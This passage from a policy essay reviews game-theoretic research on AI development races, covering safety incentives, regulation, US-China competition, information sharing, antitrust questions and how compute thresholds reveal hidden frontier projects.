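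In one of the paper's cases, the prize is 10,000, a careful team needs 100 rounds to reach it, and a careless team moves 1.5 times as fast. The shared income is 4 a round and precautions cost 1. The risk of disaster is 60 per cent and the chance of detection is 50 per cent. The paper's formulas then give each team these average earnings per round:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
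| Team is careful | 51 | 1.8 |
| Team is careless | 60.5 | 30.6 |

A careless team earns more whatever its rival does, so both end up careless and earn 30.6 when they could have had 51.

Han and colleagues don't assume that teams work this out. They simulate a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whichever behaviour has paid best, with occasional random experiments. When the prize is much larger than the income along the way, two careful teams do better than two careless ones if

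R > 1 − 1/s.

But care spreads through the population only if

R > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 arises because a careless team can win three half-prizes, a whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one. A careful team wins only half a prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. When s is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, teams still end up careless even though all would be better off if everyone were careful, so a rule that enforced care would help them all.

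When the risk of disaster is above 78 per cent, the danger makes teams careful even without a rule. When it is below 33 per cent, the paper finds that regulation could reduce welfare. At 20 per cent, for example, two careless teams earn 61.2 each per round, while two careful teams earn 51 each.

Regulators should be wary of that last result. Careless teams come out ahead only because the paper averages earnings over the rounds played, and careless teams finish in two-thirds of the time. Over the whole race, each careless team earns about 4,080 and each careful one 5,100, so haste is worth the risk only if the time it saves is very valuable. The paper also measures welfare by the developers' earnings. In the basic model a disaster hurts only the careless team, and in an extension it also hurts rivals, but neither version counts harm to the public. A government that did count it would want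 to enforce care at risks well below one in three.

Inspections achieve little in a short race. Even if caught in every round, the careless team would still average 60 against a careful rival, because it would lose its small income but keep the prize. In the deterrence test, the chance of being caught (p) would be 1, but the penalty (F) would be tiny. A penalty won't have much effect unless it puts the prize or the team's lead at risk.

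In a very long race, income earned along the way matters more than the prize, so inspections have more effect. They can even make teams more careful than is in their own interest. With a million rounds, a 30 per cent risk of disaster and a 40 per cent chance of detection, careful behaviour spreads even though two careless teams would each earn about 1.18 a round and two careful ones only 1. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, but this again doesn't count the effects on the public.

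The case for rules is stronger when more teams compete, because one careless team can beat all the careful ones and a larger field is more likely to include one. In short races, adding teams widens the range of risks at which teams need a rule to make them careful, and eliminates the range at which they would be careful without one.

### Punishing everyone, or only those who promised

A follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models careful teams that can slow down careless rivals, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them. This punishment also slows the careful team somewhat. It works well where carelessness would otherwise win, because a rival whose speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 is no longer ahead. But when the risk is low, effective punishment also stops gambles that would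 have benefited both teams.

Rewards that speed up careful teams don't have this side effect. But where carelessness would otherwise win, punishment works at least as well unless the rewards are large and cost little relative to their effect. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown, and strong sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. This supports using public money for rewards early on, while the dangers are unclear, but the case is weaker if those dangers include an irreversible disaster.

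*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines punishing only those who break a promise. Before the race, two teams can agree to be careful, and the agreement holds only if both sign. If one of them then cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A team that refuses to sign is not punished, however careless it is.

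Punishing only broken promises works because signatories are careful only with each other. They cut corners against a team that refuses to sign, so refusing no longer brings an easy win. Han (2022) compares this approach with punishing all carelessness in an overview titled *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*. Punishing only broken promises greatly reduces harmful carelessness without reducing the beneficial kind, whereas punishing all carelessness reduces both.

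The scheme needs many races, so that teams can see that signing is worthwhile and do the same. If there is only one race and one of the two teams refuses to sign, both end up careless. The scheme also needs effective punishment, since otherwise some teams sign and then cheat.

California's SB 53 similarly fines large developers that break their own safety frameworks, but it requires them to have one. Developers can promise very little in these frameworks, whereas signing in the model always means promising to be fully careful.

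### A weak rule in the wrong place

Most AI products pass through more than one company. A generalist builds a broad model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask which of the two the law should regulate.

In the simplest version of the model, the generalist brings the product up to some level of safety and the specialist can then raise it further. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each pays for the safety it adds, and the cost rises with the square of the amount. The law can set a minimum safety level for the generalist's AI model, for the finished product, or for both.

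Suppose that each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and that adding x units costs x². In the full model the companies bargain over the revenue after they learn of the rule, but an equal split keeps the example simple. These invented figures give the following results:

| Legal minimum | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
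|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for the finished product | 0 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 2 for the finished product | 0.59 | 1.41 | 2.0 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 1 for the general model and 2 for the finished product | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second row shows how a weak rule can backfire. Final safety would be 1.0 without a rule, but a minimum of 0.8 lowers it to 0.8. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach the minimum regardless, so it adds no safety. Its revenue falls from 1 to 0.8, but it saves the 0.25 it would have spent on safety and ends up slightly better off. The specialist has to provide all the safety and stops at the legal minimum.

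A much higher minimum for the finished product makes the product safer, but the specialist earns nothing. With suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without a rule. Each company would have been willing to add more safety if it could have relied on the other to do the same, and the law lets it rely on that.

Laufer and colleagues also simulated one generalist with three specialists. A weak safety minimum that applied only to the specialists made the product less safe in two of the three fields. Adding a minimum for the generalist avoided this.

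This is a good argument against regulating only the uses of AI and leaving the developers of general models alone, but not against the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, which put duties on those developers. The rule backfires only if the generalist would have spent something on safety without it. If customers won't pay for protection against a rare catastrophe, the generalist may already be spending nothing on it, and a weak rule can't reduce that spending further.

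The result also depends on how the market works. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a theoretical market with one provider, whose customers build competing products on its AI model. In that market, a safety rule for the finished products never makes the provider invest less.

### Does more competition make the race more dangerous?

Laufer's model has only one generalist, so nobody is racing to build the general model. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study such a race in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe that hurts everyone.

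If more firms share the same total industry resources, a larger part of those resources goes to speed. A simpler contest, in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the speed in the race, shows why. A firm with half of the total speed gains less from a little extra speed than a firm with a tenth, because the larger firm is already ahead of most of the competition. The gain is proportional to one minus the firm's share, which is 0.5 for the larger firm and 0.9 for the smaller.

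The paper also finds a critical market size. Above it, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose by the arrival of AGI. Suppose the winner gains 100, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of causing one (invented figures). With n equal firms, each expects

100/n − 20.

Each firm's expected payoff from racing is positive with four firms, zero with five and −7.5 with eight. Even with eight, a firm would do worse by dropping out if the risk of catastrophe stayed at 10 per cent. It would give up its chance of the prize and still share in any catastrophe, so its expected payoff would be −20. Leaving would be better only if it cut the risk below 3.75 per cent.

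According to an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, this helps explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology. They may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone, yet have no reason to slow down alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for AGI races. A loss that falls on every player, whoever causes it, cancels out when each decides whether to race. A fine or damages award that falls only on the responsible firm still affects that firm's decision, provided it would survive to pay.

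Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider four remedies, each of which helps in some circumstances:

- Consolidation leaves fewer firms and so reduces the pressure to spend on speed. Critics of licensing see fewer competitors as its main cost, but in this model that is a benefit.
- Limits on resources such as computing power always delay AGI, but they make it safer only in a crowded market. With fewer firms, extra resources can reduce the risk, because developers have enough to spend on safety as well as speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.
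- A credible commitment to go slower, such as a legally binding one, can lead rivals to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.
- A cautious public entrant, meaning a government-backed project that develops advanced systems alongside private companies, can also help. It adds a competitor, but one that puts safety before speed, and private firms may become more careful in response. This works only if the project stays cautious when it falls behind.

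The effect of adding firms is less certain than these results suggest. Polborn, one of the three economists, had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In this model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last, so a rule that missed that player might achieve little. The case for breaking up or merging AI companies therefore depends partly on which model is closer to the real industry.

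Funding can also give one developer a large lead instead of reducing the number of firms. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can produce any desired level of safety, because the developer can then both win and be careful. But making computing power cheaper for everyone can reduce safety if more capable systems are much harder to make safe. A government that subsidises computing to improve safety should therefore be selective about who receives the subsidy.

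Firms may slow down even without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can advance at any speed or pause. Both risk disaster whenever the more advanced system exceeds what safety research can handle. If the firms are level with each other, they may pause when they are only slightly past that point, but they race when they are far past it. Pausing is more likely if safety research moves quickly, the danger is high and the firms are patient. But the firms may race even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology can, because each expects the other to race. In that case, a government could help by giving each firm a reason to expect the other to hold back, and it would be wise to do so before they are far past the safe point.

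### When the racers are countries

No national law binds both the United States and China, so a race between them needs a different kind of rule. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development.

The country that builds AGI first gains A and the other gains B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of being first, which is less than a half. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. A country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival when

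(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With invented figures of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the left side is 20. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and each ends up with 50 when it could have had 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c is 30, a country that expects caution prefers to be cautious too, so mutual restraint can last.

This bears on David Sacks's complaint that American rules would bind only Americans. Suppose the United States visibly slowed its own developers. If c is 10, China would accelerate and the United States would get 30. If c is 30, China would do better to hold back too, getting 60 instead of 50. Whether a one-sided rule is naive or sensible therefore depends on how dangerous China thinks acceleration is.

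Mutual acceleration can last however large c is, because once one country accelerates, both bear the full cost and the other gains nothing by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the danger. With the figures above, if the second country added more than 20 to each country's cost, a country would do better to hold back even after its rival had accelerated.

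The paper also models a longer race in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. If c is 10 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, countries can sustain restraint if it earns each of them about 1.1 more per round than accelerating would. At 50 per cent, restraint has to earn 10 more per round than accelerating. A treaty that gave cautious countries better access to each other's markets could provide some of that extra return, but it would have to provide much more if both governments thought AGI was close.

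The countries can also agree that if one accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. That threat works only if each can tell what the other is doing, which is why the report heavily emphasizes verification.

### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

Developers in these races gain nothing by letting a rival go first, but in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm can learn from a rival's mistakes. Two firms each decide whether to release an AI system now or wait. An early release wins a larger market share and reveals whether the system is safe. A firm that waits can run imperfect private tests and also watch what happens to its rival. Because the firms use similar technology, one system's failure suggests that the other may be unsafe too.

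When the danger is fairly low, both firms may release too early for fear of losing customers. As the danger rises, they may instead wait longer than would maximise their joint profits, because each hopes the other will test the market first. When the danger is very high, neither releases early, which would also maximise their joint profits.

Firms are more likely to race to release AI systems prematurely when their technology is similar. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so the firm that releases first can take customers from a strong competitor. In some cases, a firm rushes only because it expects its rival to. Both firms would then lose little from a rule that delays them, since neither wanted to release early if the other waited.

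Choi and colleagues start with liability. Under their formula, a firm pays for the same share of the harm as it receives of the total benefit, which is its profit plus the benefit to consumers. If consumers gain three times as much as the firm, the firm receives a quarter of the benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm. It then faces the same trade-off as society. This corrects the firms' joint incentives, but each may still rush to beat the other, so the economists think direct rules based on risk may also be needed.

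Their model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm, which is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but not for published weights or a system that escapes control.

### Where the models disagree, and how to test them

Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions that researchers could check, at least in part.

| Assumption in dispute | Models that differ | Useful data |
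|---|---|---|
| Who suffers if a careless developer causes a disaster | Mainly that developer in Han and colleagues' basic model; everyone in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' | Losses to rivals, customers and the public after serious incidents |
| What happens when another firm joins the race | More risk in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model; less recklessness in Polborn's | Shares of staff and computing power that firms devote to safety before and after a strong rival enters |
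| Whether a developer can undo a bad release | It can in Choi and colleagues' model; a catastrophe is final in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | How quickly companies withdraw faulty systems, and how many copies remain in use |
| Whether safety brings in revenue | It does in Laufer and colleagues' model; it is only a cost in Han and colleagues' | Sales before and after independent safety ratings |

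Researchers also need to know how much time developers save by cutting corners. In Han and colleagues' model, if carelessness makes a team 5 per cent faster, two careful teams do better than two careless ones when the risk of disaster is above about 5 per cent. If carelessness doubles a team's speed, the risk must be above 50 per cent. Companies could record how long each safety test delays a release, and auditors could check the records.

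*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, competition for the prize, and the danger that each developer imposes on others. Measuring these separately would help in choosing a remedy. Liability can make a developer pay for the danger it creates, and a delay that applies to every developer can reduce the advantage of rushing to beat rivals. Neither does much about impatience, which would make a developer hurry even without rivals.

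Experiments can test how people respond to the incentives in a model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) does this for a race like Han's. But experiments can't show whether AI companies face those incentives. To find out, researchers need the companies' own figures on safety spending and delays. Even with those figures, it will be hard to isolate the effect of a new law, because the same few companies fall under all the state laws and there is no similar unregulated group to compare them with.

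## Does openness between rivals calm the race?

Disclosure laws, treaties and promises between companies all require developers to reveal something about their work. Whether that calms a race depends on what they reveal and to whom. A developer that knows its rival tests carefully can take the time to test carefully too. If it learns that the rival is only a month behind, it may skip tests to stay ahead.

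Developers can be open about safety, by sharing test methods, accidents and defences against theft, or about capability, by revealing how good an unreleased system is and when the next one is due. The two overlap, because a warning that a new model can break into bank networks also shows rivals how advanced the model is. A developer could give that warning only to the government, which usually has no competing product to rush out. American state laws use both approaches, making reports on new models public and keeping incident reports largely confidential.

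### When rivals know how close they are

The best-known argument against openness is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

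A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. When e is 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team has no reason to overtake once these are equal, which happens when

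s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses this level of safety, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

Suppose the gap between the teams (Δ) is 0.3 and their enmity (e) is 0.6. The leader's safety is then 0.5. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same amount, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the leader wins, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If the gap were 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 83 per cent. If the gap stayed at 0.3 but enmity fell to 0.3, the leader could be completely safe.

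To see what the information itself does, Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even that. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

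| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters more, bitter rivals (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters less, milder rivals (μ = 1, e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Full information is more dangerous in the first row. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, even two very strong teams cut corners if they are closely matched. In the second row, skill gives less protection, so teams that don't know their rivals' strength take more risks, and sharing that information reduces the danger. Armstrong and colleagues would encourage secrecy in situations like the first and sharing in situations like the second, though they note that secrecy makes it harder to build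 trust.

More teams also make the race more dangerous when capabilities are public or when nobody knows them. With μ still at 2, going from two bitter rivals to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent when capabilities are public.

AI companies can no longer be completely ignorant of their own and their rivals' progress, though such ignorance looks safest. In 2013 it was reasonable to say that research groups had little idea how close they were to powerful AI. Companies now test their own models constantly, and public rankings show how their rivals' released models perform. Governments can influence only what companies learn about each other's unreleased systems.

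The model varies only what teams know about capability, and it leaves out that one team could learn from another's accident. It therefore also isn't an argument against sharing safety methods.

### How decisive is the race?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. They define a race as more decisive when a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory. With two teams, one that leads by d wins with probability

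1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 99 per cent when m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

Revealing capabilities makes teams compete less if they discover they are far apart, but leads them to cut corners if they discover they are close. The danger from close teams outweighs the benefit only in highly decisive races. An early version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), simulates two fairly bitter rivals (μ = 1.44, e = 0.9) and finds that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. In a less decisive race, cutting corners helps little, so teams that know they are far apart quickly become more careful. Teams that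 don't know their rival's position keep taking risks because they can never be sure that the race is effectively over.

A decisiveness of 6 is not very extreme, though. At that level, a lead of 0.5, about a third of the range of capability in the simulation, wins 95 per cent of the time. Real races could well be more decisive. The draft suggests that decisiveness depends on where progress comes from. If developers mainly need more computing power for methods they already know, the one with the most chips will probably win and the race is decisive. If they still need an unknown algorithm, a laggard may find it first. Regulators who worry about publishing capability results should therefore worry more while larger training runs are driving progress.

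Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI is dangerous. In the draft's simulations, the race becomes riskier the more overall safety depends on the loser's precautions. Losers tend to be the less capable teams, which cut more corners, and each team has an incentive to rely on the other's precautions.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out

Openness about technology can also persuade a rival not to race at all. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two countries, one ahead of the other, that fund research and make discoveries at random. Most discoveries are useful but ordinary. One discovery will be transformative AI, though nobody knows which, and it will permanently benefit the country that finds it and harm the other. Research also causes occasional accidents that hurt both countries.

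Under the deal they study, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to competing. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, the leader can be sure of reaching transformative AI first, and both have fewer accidents.

Whether both sides will agree to a deal depends largely on the gap between the leader and the laggard. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race even without a deal. If they are worth more, the laggard would keep researching however far behind it was, and a deal may need a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's examples, the deal works only when the leader is two discoveries ahead, because the laggard would rather try to overtake when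 the gap is one, and the leader feels safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself when the gap is three or more.

High stakes make this kind of deal easier, because a leader with more to lose will share even when its lead is fairly large. In the same example, if losing the race means a loss of 1 per period instead of 4, the leader won't share at any gap. The deal also requires frequent discoveries, each with only a small chance of being the transformative one, and it fails at every gap if ordinary discoveries are too valuable.

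The deal can survive without verification. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret. It may still choose not to if transformative AI is far off or accidents would do serious damage, because it would be paying for research while the leader gave it technology for free, and an accident would reveal its secret work. In another extension, the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, so the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule. This works under some conditions, but bad luck can end the deal, because a leader that has found nothing new may have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating. Each extension hides only one side's conduct, so neither shows that a deal would last if both sides could cheat unseen.

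Sharing technology with the laggard sometimes prevents a race when paying it cash would not. If the leader pays cash, the gap can grow until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the money and races. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking its promise.

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them in return for promised help with civilian nuclear technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Security guarantees from allies also helped limit the spread. Some studies, however, find that civilian nuclear assistance makes a country more likely to seek a bomb.

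An AI version would be harder to arrange. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to weapons grade, but the methods behind an ordinary language model are also the starting point for more dangerous systems. If the American lead is as short as Abiri's figures suggest, China may also be too close behind the United States to accept, like the laggard that would rather overtake. The United States might do better to offer finished products, such as medical systems, than the methods for building them.

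### What people did when they could see their rival

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han, tests how people behave when they can see a rival's progress and precautions. Online participants played as companies in two-player races. In each round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Races lasted at least five rounds and averaged nine, and the player ahead at the end won 100 units.

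Each unsafe choice raised a player's chance of losing everything they had earned, though only players who won or tied could suffer this loss. The chance reached a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent for a player who was unsafe in every round. Unsafe choices could not hurt the rival or the public.

The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10 per cent version later.

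The way risk builds up in the game may explain part of the first result. In a nine-round race, one unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. That choice creates a 10 per cent risk when the maximum risk is 90 per cent and about a 7 per cent risk when the maximum is 60 per cent, so a player considering a single unsafe move faced a fairly similar gamble in both versions.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their rival had done so. For a participant who was level with the rival and had just played safe, seeing the rival play unsafe raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 80 to 90 per cent. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect of race position was only just statistically significant in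 the fullest analysis, and it lost significance when the researchers left out each participant's first choice.

These later findings are exploratory, so other researchers need to repeat them before regulators rely on them. They suggest that the effect of openness about safety may depend on what the rival is doing. A developer that sees its rival skipping tests may copy it, while one that sees its rival being careful may relax. Fernández Domingos and Han did not test whether hiding this information would help, because every participant could see the rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. Their experiment also had no regulator, inspections or fines. A useful next experiment would give some pairs a regulator that punished unsafe choices and, in other pairs, hide each rival's progress.

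### What companies may tell each other

Companies that want to share information or slow down together also have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and judge most others by their effects on competition.

Safety is hard to use as a defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may prevent enforcers from accepting safety as a reason for less competition.

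Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (2026), a legal analysis, explains what information rivals can probably share without breaking antitrust law. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports or defensive methods is similar. Discussing capabilities, training budgets or release dates is riskier, because companies compete on them. Any company may slow its own work, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation.

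Antitrust law draws this line close to the one between safety and capability, so it is most lenient about information that seems least likely to intensify a race. The hard cases are tests of dangerous abilities in unreleased models, because the results are both safety information and commercial secrets. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones. In comments to regulators, the International Center for Law & Economics said this suggests that antitrust concerns may discourage work on unreleased systems.

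Companies do share some information. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three firms were exchanging information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect Chinese competitors that copy their models by collecting the models' answers. The firms had a commercial reason to do this, so it doesn't show that they would share information about embarrassing accidents as readily. Just Security points out that the forum's members do not include any start-up or Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. A warning shared only within the forum would not reach outside developers that may need it.

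The rules have also become less clear. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 but had issued none by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but Just Security says this often takes months. That is too slow for a vulnerability that attackers are already using.

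### Exemptions, safe harbours and guidance

The dispute became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, because similar public statements by several executives are not enough.

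The proposed forms of protection differ in how much they would cover and whom they would bind.

| Protection | Who would grant it | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Congress | Puts the exempted conduct outside antitrust law | Could shelter a cartel if Congress drafts it broadly |
| Safe harbour in a statute | Congress | Protects listed activities that meet set conditions | The list may become outdated |
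| Guidance, or an opinion on one plan | Justice Department or FTC | Tells companies what the agency is unlikely to challenge | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already limits the antitrust damages that registered joint research ventures can face, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial protection for pacing agreements. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked the agencies for explicit safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy its existing exemption for cybersecurity information sharing, because even a mistaken fear of prosecution can deter cautious companies.

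Enforcers from both parties doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that combining one with regulation sounded like "moat-digging", a way to protect the leading companies from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law can accommodate safety work and has offered to meet any lab with a concern. His department was considering new guidance in September. Jonathan Kanter, who held the same post under President Biden, says that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety collaboration. Most of the experts whose views the Chamber of Commerce published in November also opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance.

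Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some lawmakers and smaller technology companies fear that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers. An American exemption would not bind European regulators. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines cooperation between AI developers under Article 101 of the EU treaty, which bans anti-competitive agreements but allows some that bring wider benefits. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that EU regulators would need to be persuaded to allow such cooperation.

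Guidance is probably enough for ordinary safety information, and the agencies could issue it without waiting for Congress. It is much less useful for a joint slowdown, because private plaintiffs could still bring an antitrust case and collect three times their losses if they won. A law that imposed the same delay on every frontier developer would be better than permission to agree on one. Officials would set the terms, and the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private agreement.

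The government could also pass warnings between developers. A developer that found a dangerous flaw would report it confidentially, and an agency would tell every other developer how to check for it, without naming the source or describing the model. This would share safety information while revealing little about who was ahead. The warnings would also reach companies outside the Frontier Model Forum. California's yearly summary of incident reports would come too late to help a rival whose model had the same flaw.

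## Can projects outside the rules be found and reached?

If AI research can be done in a garage, as McGinnis claimed in 2010, governments are unlikely to find every project. But a few years later, according to LessWrong, Scherer thought regulation could work because governments and large corporations were becoming more prominent in AI research.

A government has to find a project and reach it, either by penalizing the developer or by withholding something the developer wants. American chip controls suggest that reaching a project can be harder than finding it.

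### Garages and power stations

A garage could hold a server with eight leading chips from 2023, each performing 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, the server would need about 400 years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the state laws start to apply. Ten thousand such chips would need about four months and, with cooling and other equipment, would draw roughly 14 megawatts, as much as about 12,000 American homes. A developer with 100,000 chips could finish in 12 days but would need about 140 megawatts, and no electricity company supplies that much without knowing who the customer is.

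A small amateur project also couldn't afford 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million if chips run at 40 per cent of full speed and rent for $2 an hour (rough assumptions).

Outsiders can also see data centres being built. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of capacity over the previous few years. Meta's data centres worldwide had about the same capacity in early 2024.

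Scherer was right, then, about frontier training. McGinnis had partly allowed for this by limiting his claim about enforcement to "current levels of technology". Even a developer with a better algorithm usually needs a large data centre to turn it into a frontier system.

Chip records are less reassuring, because *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that about a million chips will remain unaccounted for. If they are as fast as the chips above, 1% of them could perform 10^26 operations in four months. Someone would still have to gather and power those chips, so a hidden frontier project is more likely to belong to a state or a large company than to a few enthusiasts.

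### How a fixed threshold loses reach

As training methods improve, developers need less computation to produce the same abilities. The table shows how the computation needed for a result that takes 10^26 operations today would fall if efficiency improved threefold or sixfold a year. The times are for 10,000 of the same chips running at full speed.

| Years from now | Operations, threefold | Time, threefold | Operations, sixfold | Time, sixfold |
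|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 116 days | 10^26 | 116 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 39 days | 1.7 × 10^25 | 19 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 13 days | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4 days | 4.6 × 10^23 | 13 hours |

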